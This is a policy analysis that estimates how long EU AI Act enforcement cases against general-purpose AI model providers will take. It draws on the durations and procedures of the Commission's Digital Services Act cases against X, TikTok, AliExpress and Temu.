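# Forecasting how fast the EU's AI Office will enforce the AI Act, from the length of Digital Services Act cases

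## The two laws and what is being forecast

The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act are European Union laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces directly against large technology companies. The DSA covers online platforms and search engines, and the Commission has supervised the largest of them under it since 2023. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office has had the power since 2 August 2026 to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

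By 6 December 2026 the Commission had opened no formal case against any of these providers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that day that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", according to a spokesperson. A forecast of how long an AI Act case will take therefore has to use other evidence, and the Commission's DSA cases are the obvious source.

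### What the DSA requires of very large platforms

Some DSA rules apply to every online platform, but the strictest apply only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, and that the Commission has formally designated. It designated the first 19 on 25 April 2023 (European Commission, *Digital Services Act*, 2023). These were 17 platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, Amazon's store and Twitter (now X), and two search engines, Google Search and Bing. The companies had four months to comply. The duties took effect on 25 August 2023 (Agence Europe, *DSA rules for very large online platforms and search engines*).

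The central duty is risk assessment. Under Article 34 of the law (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022), a provider must look for "systemic risks" that arise from the design or use of its service, both at least once a year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists the main kinds: the spread of illegal content; gender-based violence; and harm to human rights, elections, public security, public health or children. The provider must then reduce the risks it finds.

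Very large platforms also have more concrete duties. They must undergo independent audits, offer at least one way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling the user, publish a searchable record of their advertisements and give researchers access to data. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. National regulators supervise the smaller platforms, and the rest of this report leaves out their cases.

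### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The duties for models come in two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give usable information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally falls under these rules if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows for exceptions, so some models that meet these criteria may not be covered and some that don't may be. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork.

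The heavier tier is for models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs there once its training passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure, and the Commission can add others by designation. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A provider that crosses it, or learns that it will, has two weeks at most to notify the Commission. It must then:

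- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce risks on the scale of the whole EU;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect both the model and the machines it runs on against theft and misuse.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers officials have in mind, which include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not.

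The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the model rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists its powers in ascending order. The Office can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a provider to fix a problem or, at the extreme, to withdraw the model from the market. Providers face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access.

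The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The fining power took effect a year later, according to the text of *Article 113* at artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the investigative powers also took effect on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, has since postponed other parts of the Act but left that date unchanged, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so an early case would almost certainly concern a newer model.

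The DSA had no such year of duties without enforcement. The AI Office spent its year collecting information from providers and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as "a first tool of choice". This could make enforcement faster or slower. The Office starts with a year's knowledge of the firms, but it is also in the habit of settling problems through conversation, and problems settled that way never become cases.

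### Forecasting from a reference class

Reference-class forecasting means predicting how long something will take from how long similar things took, before looking at the particulars. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. The householder could judge whether the plan is realistic, or she could call the builder's last ten kitchen customers. If a typical kitchen took eleven weeks and two of the ten customers are still waiting, then eleven weeks or somewhat more is the better first guess, however convincing the plan. The ten kitchens are the reference class and the typical wait is the base rate. She then adjusts for the particulars, perhaps adding two weeks because her house has old wiring. The main difficulty is choosing similar cases. Ten bathrooms would mislead her, and so might ten kitchens fitted by a much larger crew.

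### Why the DSA is the closest precedent

Christoph argues that the "closest precedent" for the AI Office is the Commission's enforcement of the DSA against very large platforms. The strongest reason is that the Commission is the enforcer in both cases. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a longer record, but national authorities enforce it, and the result depends heavily on which one handles the case. Ireland's authority leads on most of the large American platforms, so a forecast from GDPR cases would largely reflect how that authority works. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that it dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision and has never completed an inquiry into Google.

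The Commission's powers under the two laws are also alike, and both draw on competition law. The Commission has described its DSA powers as similar to those it holds in antitrust proceedings, and Christoph finds a close resemblance to competition law in the AI Act's provision for commitments, which are promises by a company that the Commission makes legally binding. Antitrust would supply many more cases for the reference class, but those cases are about market power and economic harm. DSA cases are at least partly about whether a company has properly assessed and reduced the risks its own product creates, and the AI Act raises almost the same question for the most advanced models.

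Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta run very large platforms or search engines and also develop models. OpenAI joined them on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) discusses this step. The Commission had already applied the DSA to generative AI in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into X over the Grok chatbot after sexualised fake images spread on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). Most of the companies under each law are foreign, but American firms make up a smaller share under the DSA. Peers counts nearly half of the companies with very large platforms as non-American, with Chinese firms prominent among them, while Mistral is the only one of the six Code signatories above from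 outside the United States.

For these reasons, the DSA is the closest available match, though not necessarily a good one. Four differences could invalidate the comparison.

The AI Office has far fewer firms to investigate than the DSA team. The Commission's list of services designated under the DSA had 25 live entries in July 2026, and the Commission added three more in August, whereas the most capable AI models come from a handful of companies. The AI Office can concentrate on those companies, but it will also gain experience slowly, and Christoph points out that it began with fewer staff than the DSA team had.

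The evidence in AI Act cases is more technical than in DSA cases. The Commission's first DSA fine, against X in December 2025, concerned its blue-tick badges, its advertising record and researchers' access to its data. An outsider can check much of this by using the site. But Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to judge whether a company tested a model hard enough for its ability to help with a cyberattack.

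American pressure may weigh more heavily on enforcement of the AI Act than of the DSA. Zenner and Koomen object that the Commission negotiates trade and security with the same governments whose companies it polices. Soares reported that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in the summer of 2026, under a separate competition law for digital markets, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission was able to bring DSA cases against Chinese-owned platforms and European pornography sites, but it has much less room under the AI Act to choose targets that the US government does not care about.

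Finally, companies replace their models quickly. X was still recognisably the same service when its case ended, but a model could be off the market before the Commission finishes investigating it. Officials would then have to pursue the company's general practices or accept that part of the case file is out of date.

### What "how fast" means

People who ask how fast the AI Office will act may mean the time until it opens a case, until it issues preliminary findings (its written statement of the suspected breaches), until something legally binding happens, or until the company behaves differently. The case against X is the best illustration because it has gone through all the formal stages. The dates come from the European Commission's list of designated services.

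| Stage of the X case | Date | Time since opening |
|---|---|---|
| Commission opens formal proceedings | 18 December 2023 | – |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | just under 7 months |
| Fine of €120 million | 5 December 2025 | about 23½ months |
| Commission accepts X's plan for ending the breach | 15 July 2026 | just under 31 months |

Both "about seven months" and "more than two and a half years" are defensible answers to the same imprecise question about one company.

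The time until a case opens has to be counted from a date before the opening. The Commission opened the X case, its first under the DSA, 115 days after the duties took effect. Counting 115 days from 2 August 2026 gives 25 November, and no AI Act case had been opened by then. One precedent is limited evidence, and requests for information don't always lead to a case. Amazon's store received three between November 2023 and July 2024, and two years later the Commission had still opened no proceedings against it. The AI Office sent its own first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

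The time until a company changes its conduct matters most to the public and is the hardest interval to measure. It can be very short. TikTok suspended a rewards feature in its TikTok Lite app within two days of the Commission opening a case about it in April 2024. Conduct may also never change. Zenner and Koomen hold that enforcement rarely changes conduct, and cite a report that Google earned back a €2.4 billion antitrust fine within two weeks of trading. Even the last row of the table records only that the Commission approved X's plan, not that X has carried it out.

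The main question is how many months will pass from the day the Commission opens its first formal case against a provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act until it issues preliminary findings, and how many until a binding outcome. The forecast separately estimates the wait from 2 August 2026 to the opening of that case, and any change in the company's conduct. A binding outcome is either a decision that the provider broke the law, usually with a fine, or commitments that the Commission has made binding. Cases about chatbot labels or banned uses of AI do not count, because those rules apply to finished AI systems and national authorities enforce many of them. The forecast counts to the day the Commission adopts its decision, even if the company goes to court afterwards, as X did.

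## The steps of a case and the time limits on each

Neither the DSA nor the AI Act sets a deadline for finishing a case. Both fix the order of the main steps and put time limits on a few of them. Those limits add up to a few weeks, which is the shortest time in which the Commission could lawfully decide, but they account for very little of the length of a case like X's. The order of the steps matters more for the forecast, because the AI Act allows the Commission to reach some binding results before it opens a case.

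### A case under the Digital Services Act

A DSA case usually begins with a request for information. Under Article 67, the Commission can make the request simply or by formal decision. It can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for a false or incomplete answer to either kind of request, but it can fine the company for not answering only if it made the request by decision. The law requires answers "within a reasonable period", and the Commission decides how long that is.

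Some matters end with a request for information. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), a civil society complaint prompted a request to LinkedIn, which then announced changes to its use of sensitive data in targeted advertising. If the replies don't satisfy the Commission, it can open formal proceedings. Article 66 requires only that it suspects a breach. The law sets no minimum number of requests and no deadline for opening a case or dropping the matter.

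Article 65 allows the Commission to use its investigative powers before it opens a case. It can demand documents, interview willing witnesses, inspect offices and order access to databases and algorithms, and it continues this work after the opening. Opening a case removes it from national regulators, who must give the Commission the information they have. It also allows the Commission to accept binding commitments and to order interim measures if users face an urgent risk of serious damage. Interim measures last for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew.

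In practice, the investigation ends when the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. These must explain what the Commission is considering ordering, or what it thinks the company should do. The company then has at least 14 days to reply under Article 79. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, must give its views within the same period, so consulting it adds no time.

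The company also gets its first access to the Commission's file at this point. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023), it receives every document that the findings mention, with trade secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the rest of the file without redactions. The company must name them in advance, and they may not tell it what is in those documents. If they think the company needs to see a particular document, they have one week to ask for a version that it can read.

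When the Commission wants to disclose information that its owner considers confidential, the owner has a week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information. The company's written reply is limited to 50 pages, though the Commission can allow more if the issues are unusually complex.

The next step has no time limit. The Commission can close the case if it finds no breach, make the company's commitments binding under Article 71, or adopt a non-compliance decision under Article 73. It can make commitments binding at any point during the proceedings, and it can reopen the case if the company breaks them. A non-compliance decision may include a fine but doesn't have to.

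A company that has broken one of the special duties of very large platforms must then draw up an action plan. The Commission sets the date for submitting it. After fining the shopping platform Temu, for example, it gave the company until 28 August 2026, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. Once the plan arrives, Article 75 gives the Board one month to comment and the Commission another month to accept or reject it. No other step in the procedure has a deadline for a Commission decision. In X's case, a little over seven months passed between the fine and the approval of the plan, so the two months set by Article 75 covered less than a third of that time.

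### The route under the AI Act

The AI Office's informal technical compliance dialogues with providers continued after its powers took effect in August 2026. According to the European Commission, the Office planned to "if anything, intensify" them, and to use its formal powers where dialogue proved insufficient. No article of the Act limits how long these dialogues can last, and the public may never learn what a provider agreed to change.

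The DSA team also talks to companies. In a written answer to the European Parliament (*Parliamentary question*, 2025), Virkkunen listed "regulatory dialogues" among the Commission's enforcement actions, alongside requests for information and orders to retain data. So the main difference is that the AI Office has announced a preference for dialogue.

The first formal step is a request for documents or information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending one. This dialogue is separate from the informal dialogues, and the Office has similar options before the later steps. The Commission sets a deadline for the reply in each request. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Office can also ask the Commission to send a request.

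A provider can be fined for ignoring any such request, because the AI Act doesn't distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions as the DSA does. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a ceiling of 3% of turnover both for withholding information and for other breaches, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information. A case about missing documents would be much easier to prove than one about inadequate safety testing, so the first AI Act case could be unusually quick if it is about missing documents.

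The Office's next power is to evaluate the model itself, with or without outside experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may do this in two situations: when the provider's answers are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a formal alert from the scientific panel. Before evaluating the model, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board's advice therefore comes early in an AI Act case, while the DSA's board gives its opinion near the end. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to consult the AI Board on preliminary findings.

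Evaluation may be hard to avoid in the most serious cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request to fix missing documentation needs no evaluation, and neither does a fine, at least on the wording of Article 101. The Commission could therefore fine a provider for a poor risk assessment without testing its model, though it might still want test results before challenging a company that knows the model far better than it does.

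Article 93 also provides for commitments. If the AI Office worries that a model could help an amateur carry out a cyberattack, it can start a structured dialogue. The provider may then offer stronger safeguards, and the Commission can make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. The Commission can use all its powers in Article 93 before opening proceedings, whereas under the DSA a company can offer commitments only during them, and this difference affects how to count.

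The first binding outcome could therefore come without a formal case. Christoph thinks such early commitments could produce real results "without years of litigation". A forecast that measures time from the day a case opens would miss them, so they need a separate probability. They are also narrower than DSA commitments. Only providers of models with systemic risk can offer them, and only to reduce such a risk. They could not settle a dispute about copyright policy or a missing summary of training material.

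Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond, as under the DSA. The procedure doesn't end with an action plan, so the Commission would have to use its separate power to request measures, and could fine the provider again for ignoring them.

### The procedural rules and the industry's objections

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains most of the detail on AI Act cases. The Commission consulted on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It adopted the final version on 20 July, and the rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The enforcement powers had taken effect eight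 days earlier.

Much of the text follows the DSA's procedural regulation almost word for word, especially the rules on the case file. The Commission has evidently chosen to run the two kinds of case in much the same way, which is another reason to use DSA cases as the reference class.

In its consultation response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, welcomed the draft for bringing "much-needed legal certainty". CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted substantial changes but got few of them.

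Article 5 allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding of a breach (one that looks sound at first sight), and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The DSA power is weaker because the Commission can use it only in the context of proceedings and must give each order an end date.

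CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had no right to give itself this power, because the AI Act provides for such measures only against finished AI systems and a regulation that implements a law cannot go beyond it. If the power stayed, the association wanted providers to have a right to be heard first, and the Commission to have evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept the power and added neither safeguard to the article.

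The objection is partly persuasive, because Article 93 mentions restricting, withdrawing and recalling models, but not doing so provisionally on a prima facie finding. The missing hearing may matter less. CCIA Europe was asking for a right from Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that the AI Act already extends the procedural rights in that article to model providers. Either way, a company that suddenly lost the European market would have a strong reason to sue. An interim order would be the fastest strong action open to the AI Office, but it would not count as a binding outcome in this forecast, because it neither establishes a breach nor settles the case.

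The industry won a partial concession on the time for replying to preliminary findings. The draft set a minimum of 14 days, as under the DSA. CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, which it described as the standard in competition law. The final minimum is 21 days. Under Article 13, a provider can also ask for more time, and the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation.

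The 50-page limit stayed, although CCIA Europe had asked for a waiver in complex technical cases. Annexes that serve only as evidence don't count towards the limit. The AI regulation lacks the waiver that the DSA regulation contains, which is odd because it leaves a company defending its method of testing for dangerous capabilities with less room to explain itself than a platform defending its advertising archive.

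The association also worried that source code and trade secrets could leak through access to the file. It wanted outsiders to see only what they needed, and owners of confidential material to have more than a week to object when many documents were in dispute. Article 8 keeps the DSA arrangement, which gives outside counsel and experts full access, and Article 9 keeps the one-week limit. The extensions in Article 13 apply to time limits that the Commission sets, so they probably don't apply to the one-week limit, which is written into the regulation.

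Article 6 allows the Commission to reopen a closed case if, for example, the provider breaks its commitments, the Commission relied on misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. CCIA Europe wanted to allow reopening only on significant new evidence relevant to the original case, but the final list of grounds is open-ended. Because these models change so often, many ordinary upgrades could count as "a significant change to the systemic risks".

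The limitation period in Article 10 is the nearest thing to a final deadline. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period. If a provider abandons an unlawful practice on 1 September 2026, the Commission has until September 2031 to fine it. A request for information in March 2028 would move that deadline to March 2033. Later steps can extend the period again, but not beyond September 2036, ten years after the practice ended.

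The limitation period starts only when the practice stops, and even an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts it. CCIA Europe asked for investigations to pause the period rather than reset it, for a closed list of the steps that affect it, and for an absolute ten-year limit. The Commission accepted none of these requests, and any time a decision spends before the EU's Court of Justice is added to the ten years. The DSA's rules are the same in substance. A separate five-year period, in Article 11, applies to collecting a fine once it is final.

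### How much of a case's length the law explains

The DSA's enforcement articles set no deadline for the Commission to finish a case, and neither do Article 101 of the AI Act or its implementing regulation. Pinsent Masons noted this about the DSA when the X case opened, and said that the length of an investigation depends on its complexity, the company's cooperation and the rights of the defence. The table below lists the time limits that do exist.

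| Step | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a request for information | Commission sets a reasonable period | Commission sets the period |
| From opening to preliminary findings | No limit | No limit |
| Reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Board's views on the findings | Within the same period | No such step |
| Objection to disclosing confidential material | One week | One week |
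| From reply to final decision | No limit | No limit |
| Decision on the action plan | Up to two months after it arrives | No such step |
| Last date for a fine | Five years, renewable up to ten, plus time in court | Five years, renewable up to ten, plus time in court |

We can work out the fastest lawful case from these time limits. Suppose the Commission issues preliminary findings on Monday 1 March 2027 and starts counting the next day. Under the DSA, the company's reply and the Board's views would be due by 15 March, and the Commission could adopt its decision on 16 March. Under the AI Act, the reply would be due by 22 March, and the Commission could adopt its decision on 23 March. The stage before preliminary findings adds nothing to the minimum, because the Commission could lawfully open the case and issue the findings on the same day.

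A more cautious calculation allows for a dispute about the file. Outside counsel might take their full week to request a document, its owner might take a week to object, and the Commission would then have to wait another week before disclosing it. If all of this happened before the time for replying began, the minimum would rise to five weeks under the DSA and six under the AI Act. These minimums exclude the time officials need to read the reply and write a decision, which the law doesn't provide for.

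In the X case, 511 days passed between the preliminary findings and the fine. The 14-day minimum for a reply is less than 3% of that wait, and about 2% of the time from the opening of the case to the fine. The five-week version is about 7% of the wait. The Commission may well have given X longer than the minimum, but even two months, the most that CCIA Europe later requested for AI companies, would be only about an eighth of the wait.

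Even officials have misjudged how long DSA cases take. In June 2024 Gerard de Graaf, the Commission's technology envoy in San Francisco and one of the people behind the DSA, said the Commission "will not take more time than needed". Euronews reported his expectation under the headline *DSA probes wrapped up in months, Commission's US tech envoy says* (2024). The first DSA fine came more than 17 months later.

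The delay must come mainly from causes outside the formal timetable. DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025), published nine days before the X fine, attributed the slow pace to the law's complexity and the political climate. Both could affect AI Act cases at least as strongly. By comparison, the extra week that model providers have to reply is too short to justify adjusting the base rate.

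The Commission can investigate before it opens a case, so its choice of opening date partly determines how long the case appears to last. The AI Office could spend a year on dialogues, requests and evaluations, open proceedings only when it had most of its evidence, and issue preliminary findings within weeks. The DSA team had the same freedom, but it opened the X case early and did much of its investigating afterwards. If the AI Office opens a case late, that is a reason to expect a shorter wait between the opening and the preliminary findings.

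## Cases that ended in a fine or in commitments

Between August 2024 and July 2026, the European Commission reached six binding outcomes under the DSA, in cases against four companies. The table lists the outcomes in the order the cases opened, using the dates in the Commission's list of designated services. All day counts run from the opening of formal proceedings.

| Matter | Opened | Preliminary findings | Binding outcome |
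|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmark, advertising archive, researchers' access | 18 December 2023 | Day 207 | €120 million fine, day 718 |
| TikTok: advertising archive | 19 February 2024 | Day 451 | Commitments, day 655 |
| AliExpress: most of the original concerns | 14 March 2024 | None | Commitments, day 461 |
| AliExpress: illegal products | 14 March 2024 | Day 461 | €550 million fine, day 858 |
| TikTok Lite: rewards programme | 22 April 2024 | None | Commitments, day 105 |
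| Temu: risk assessment | 31 October 2024 | Day 270 | €200 million fine, day 574 |

The fastest outcome took three and a half months and the slowest took more than 28 months. Several outcomes settled only part of a case. The Commission is still investigating X, TikTok and Temu on other points it raised when it opened those cases.

### Two advertising archives

The Commission opened its case against X over a broad set of suspicions, including illegal content and the manipulation of information. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) summarises the three narrower matters that the fine covered. X sold its blue checkmark in a way that deceived users and exposed them to impersonation and other scams. Its advertising archive was too opaque and unreliable for researchers to examine properly. Its terms of service barred researchers from collecting public data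 themselves, and its official procedure for requesting access put further obstacles in their way.

Any user of the site could see most of this evidence, which probably helps explain why the Commission issued its preliminary findings on day 207, sooner than in any of the other cases. Work on the rest of the X investigation may account for some of the 511-day wait that followed, and critics have also blamed trade talks with the United States. Arguments over documents may have added to the wait, since X later complained in court that the Commission had denied it full access to the file. A shortage of evidence is an unlikely reason, because officials had already set out the breaches they suspected.

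TikTok's archive is a useful comparison because Article 39 of the DSA applies to both TikTok and X. The Commission opened the TikTok case two months after the X case, as part of a wider investigation, and took more than twice as long to reach preliminary findings. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, TikTok then settled by promising to show each advertisement in full, as users see it in their feeds, including the web addresses it links to, and to update the archive more quickly. The Commission said the commitments met all the concerns in its preliminary findings.

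The Commission accepted those commitments on 5 December 2025, the same day it fined X and 204 days after its preliminary findings against TikTok. If it had moved as quickly after its preliminary findings against X, it would have fined the company around the start of February 2025, ten months earlier than it did. A settlement is less work for officials, who don't have to prove a breach, calculate a fine or write a decision that will survive a court challenge. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the X decision also dealt with the checkmark and researchers' access.

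### Illegal products on Temu and AliExpress

Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that complaints from BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, helped prompt the investigation of Temu, a Chinese-owned shopping platform. BEUC filed them in May 2024, before the Commission designated Temu a very large online platform on 31 May. The Commission sent Temu requests for information in June and October and opened proceedings on 31 October, about a month after the strictest duties began to apply to the company.

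The Commission fined Temu for assessing its risks badly. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often its customers would come across illegal goods. It also failed to properly examine whether its recommendations, or the influencers it paid to promote products, could spread those goods further.

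To prove that Temu had underestimated the risk, the Commission had an independent testing organisation pose as an ordinary customer, buy a selection of goods and test them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained too much of a restricted chemical or had small parts that could come off and choke a child. Officials compared these results, along with data from customs and product-safety authorities, with what Temu had written. They could show that the company's estimate was far too low without access to its algorithms. Because the duty was to assess the risk, they also didn't have to trace an injury to a particular charger.

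BEUC had been doing similar work. In February 2025 it published tests that found phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm, in toys from Temu at up to 240 times the legal limit. The Commission issued its preliminary findings in July 2025 and fined Temu in May 2026, the fastest of the three fines. The decision closed only one of the four parts of the case. The other three concern addictive design, the transparency of recommendations and researchers' access to data.

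A Temu spokesperson told Jahangir that the fine was disproportionate and that the decision concerned the company's first assessment, which "does not reflect the current state of our systems". But the Commission had also considered an interim assessment from 2025. Still, any company that changes its product quickly can make the same objection, which becomes more plausible the longer a case lasts.

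The case against AliExpress, the marketplace owned by China's Alibaba group, was much wider. The opening decision covered risk assessment and mitigation, content moderation, complaints, advertising, recommendations, seller traceability, and researchers' access to data. On 18 June 2025 the Commission accepted commitments on most of these matters. The same day, it issued preliminary findings on the risk of illegal products, which the commitments did not cover.

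The commitments therefore didn't protect AliExpress from a fine on the remaining points. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, adds that the Commission found the commitments lacked specific, measurable targets and outside verification. This criticism is strange because the Commission had accepted the commitments itself, and particularly because the IP Helpdesk's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over illegal product risks* (2026) describes them as still binding and subject to independent monitoring.

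The fine came 397 days after the findings. It covered a failure to reduce risks as well as to assess them, and much of the evidence, described in CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, concerned the company's inner workings. AliExpress had not properly considered whether it employed enough moderators for their workload. It measured its performance with a single indicator that did not show whether banned products were reappearing in similar forms. Sellers got round its checks by listing goods in the wrong category, and shops it had penalised could keep trading. In its own tests, the Commission found that AliExpress recommended or advertised many illegal products to customers before removing them.

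The Temu and AliExpress decisions both cite formal requests for information, all of which the Commission sent before it opened the cases. After opening them, it still needed 270 days to reach preliminary findings against Temu and 461 against AliExpress. The fine came 699 days after the first request for Temu, 785 for X and 987 for AliExpress, which is the same order as when we count from the opening of each case. Much work evidently remains after early requests, which is a reason for caution about assuming that the AI Office could finish quickly if it asked its questions first.

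### A rewards programme that lasted two more days

In April 2024 TikTok had just launched a programme in France and Spain that gave users of TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app, points for watching videos and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not first assessed the programme's risks, especially the risk of addiction among children.

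The Commission requested information on 17 April. Five days later it opened proceedings, made a second request by formal decision and said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards on 24 April. On 5 August the Commission made TikTok's commitments binding. The company had committed to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to launch another to get round the withdrawal.

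The Commission did not need to issue preliminary findings because TikTok gave up everything the Commission objected to. Even so, the binding decision came 103 days after TikTok suspended the feature. The case was about as easy as the Commission could hope for, since it involved one new feature that the company had already switched off. A forecaster would need a good reason to give much weight to an AI Act case ending within three and a half months of opening.

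### Why some cases took longer

The durations give little support to the idea that a breach of a transparency rule is easier to prove than a poor risk assessment. The idea seems reasonable, because an archive either has a working search function or it doesn't, whereas people can disagree about how thorough an assessment ought to be. But the Commission took an average of 329 days to reach preliminary findings in the X and TikTok archive cases, against about 366 for Temu and AliExpress. The average time to a binding outcome was about 687 days for the transparency matters and 716 for the risk assessments. A difference of about a month means very little with two cases on each side, especially when the times to the two risk-assessment fines differ by 284 days.

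Temu is the clearest counterexample, because the fastest fine of all was for a bad risk assessment. Perhaps cases move faster when officials can get the evidence without the company's help. That would group Temu's chargers with X's checkmark, and it would explain why AliExpress took so much longer, since the Commission had to examine its staffing and internal procedures. TikTok fits this explanation less well, because its advertising archive was also open to outside inspection, but the preliminary findings took 451 days, only ten fewer than those against AliExpress. The Commission opened three separate cases against TikTok in 2024, so officials may have dealt with something more urgent first.

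The revised idea is still more useful for an AI Act case. Officials can read a provider's risk assessment and look for the weakness they found in Temu's, which made general statements with little evidence about the actual product. It is harder to find out whether the provider's conclusions are wrong, because the AI Office would have to test the model for dangerous abilities, and there is no established safety standard for that as there is for a phone charger.

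The scope of each decision probably also affects how long it takes. The Commission's decision against Temu covered only the duty to assess risks and left three strands for later. In the AliExpress case, the Commission had to establish failures both to assess and to reduce risks, after more than a year on a case that covered almost everything a marketplace does. The Commission can divide a case and decide one part first, so the time to a first binding outcome is the time needed for whichever part is ready soonest. The first outcome in an AI Act case may likewise cover only a fraction of what the Commission alleges when it opens the case.

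Companies also appear to settle when they have to give up little. TikTok withdrew a programme that was a few weeks old and operated in two countries, and later agreed to put more information in an archive that few of its users will open. AliExpress is the best evidence, because it settled some parts of a case and fought others. It made promises about advertising transparency and complaint handling, but it did not settle the dispute over illegal products, where a remedy could mean hiring moderators and turning away sellers.

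Explaining these settlements by how little the concessions cost risks circular reasoning, because nobody outside the companies knows those costs, and a concession can seem cheap just because a company made it. X's case is also hard to explain this way. Improving an advertising archive should cost X about as much as it costs TikTok, but X promised many of the same improvements only after the Commission fined it. The checkmark may have been harder to give up because it brought in subscription revenue. But X could have tried to settle the other two points separately, as AliExpress did with most of its case, so the company's attitude to the regulator probably mattered at least as much as the cost.

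Settlements were faster overall, taking 105, 461 and 655 days, compared with 574, 718 and 858 days for the fines. But two of the three settlements took more than 15 months, so a case can be slow even when the company cooperates.

TikTok Lite is the only case that provides evidence on interim measures. The threat of such measures probably hastened TikTok's suspension of the programme, which came within two days. It is impossible to tell whether the threat also shortened the rest of the case, because TikTok had little reason to fight for the programme anyway. Companies sometimes drop a feature under much weaker pressure, as LinkedIn did when it changed its targeted advertising after a request for information, with no threat and no formal case. The Commission's list records no threat of interim measures against X, Temu or AliExpress. A threat to suspend a central part of any of those services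 might have led to a lawsuit instead of a concession.

The length of a case may also depend on whether the Commission is handling a similar one. The Commission opened the Temu case 231 days after the AliExpress case, but issued the two sets of preliminary findings only 40 days apart and the two fines 53 days apart. It also concluded the two advertising-archive matters on the same day, although its preliminary findings in them were ten months apart. Officials may have worked out what the law requires of a marketplace, or of an advertising archive, and then applied the answer to both companies. If so, Temu's case was short partly because it opened after the Commission had already spent months on the same questions with AliExpress.

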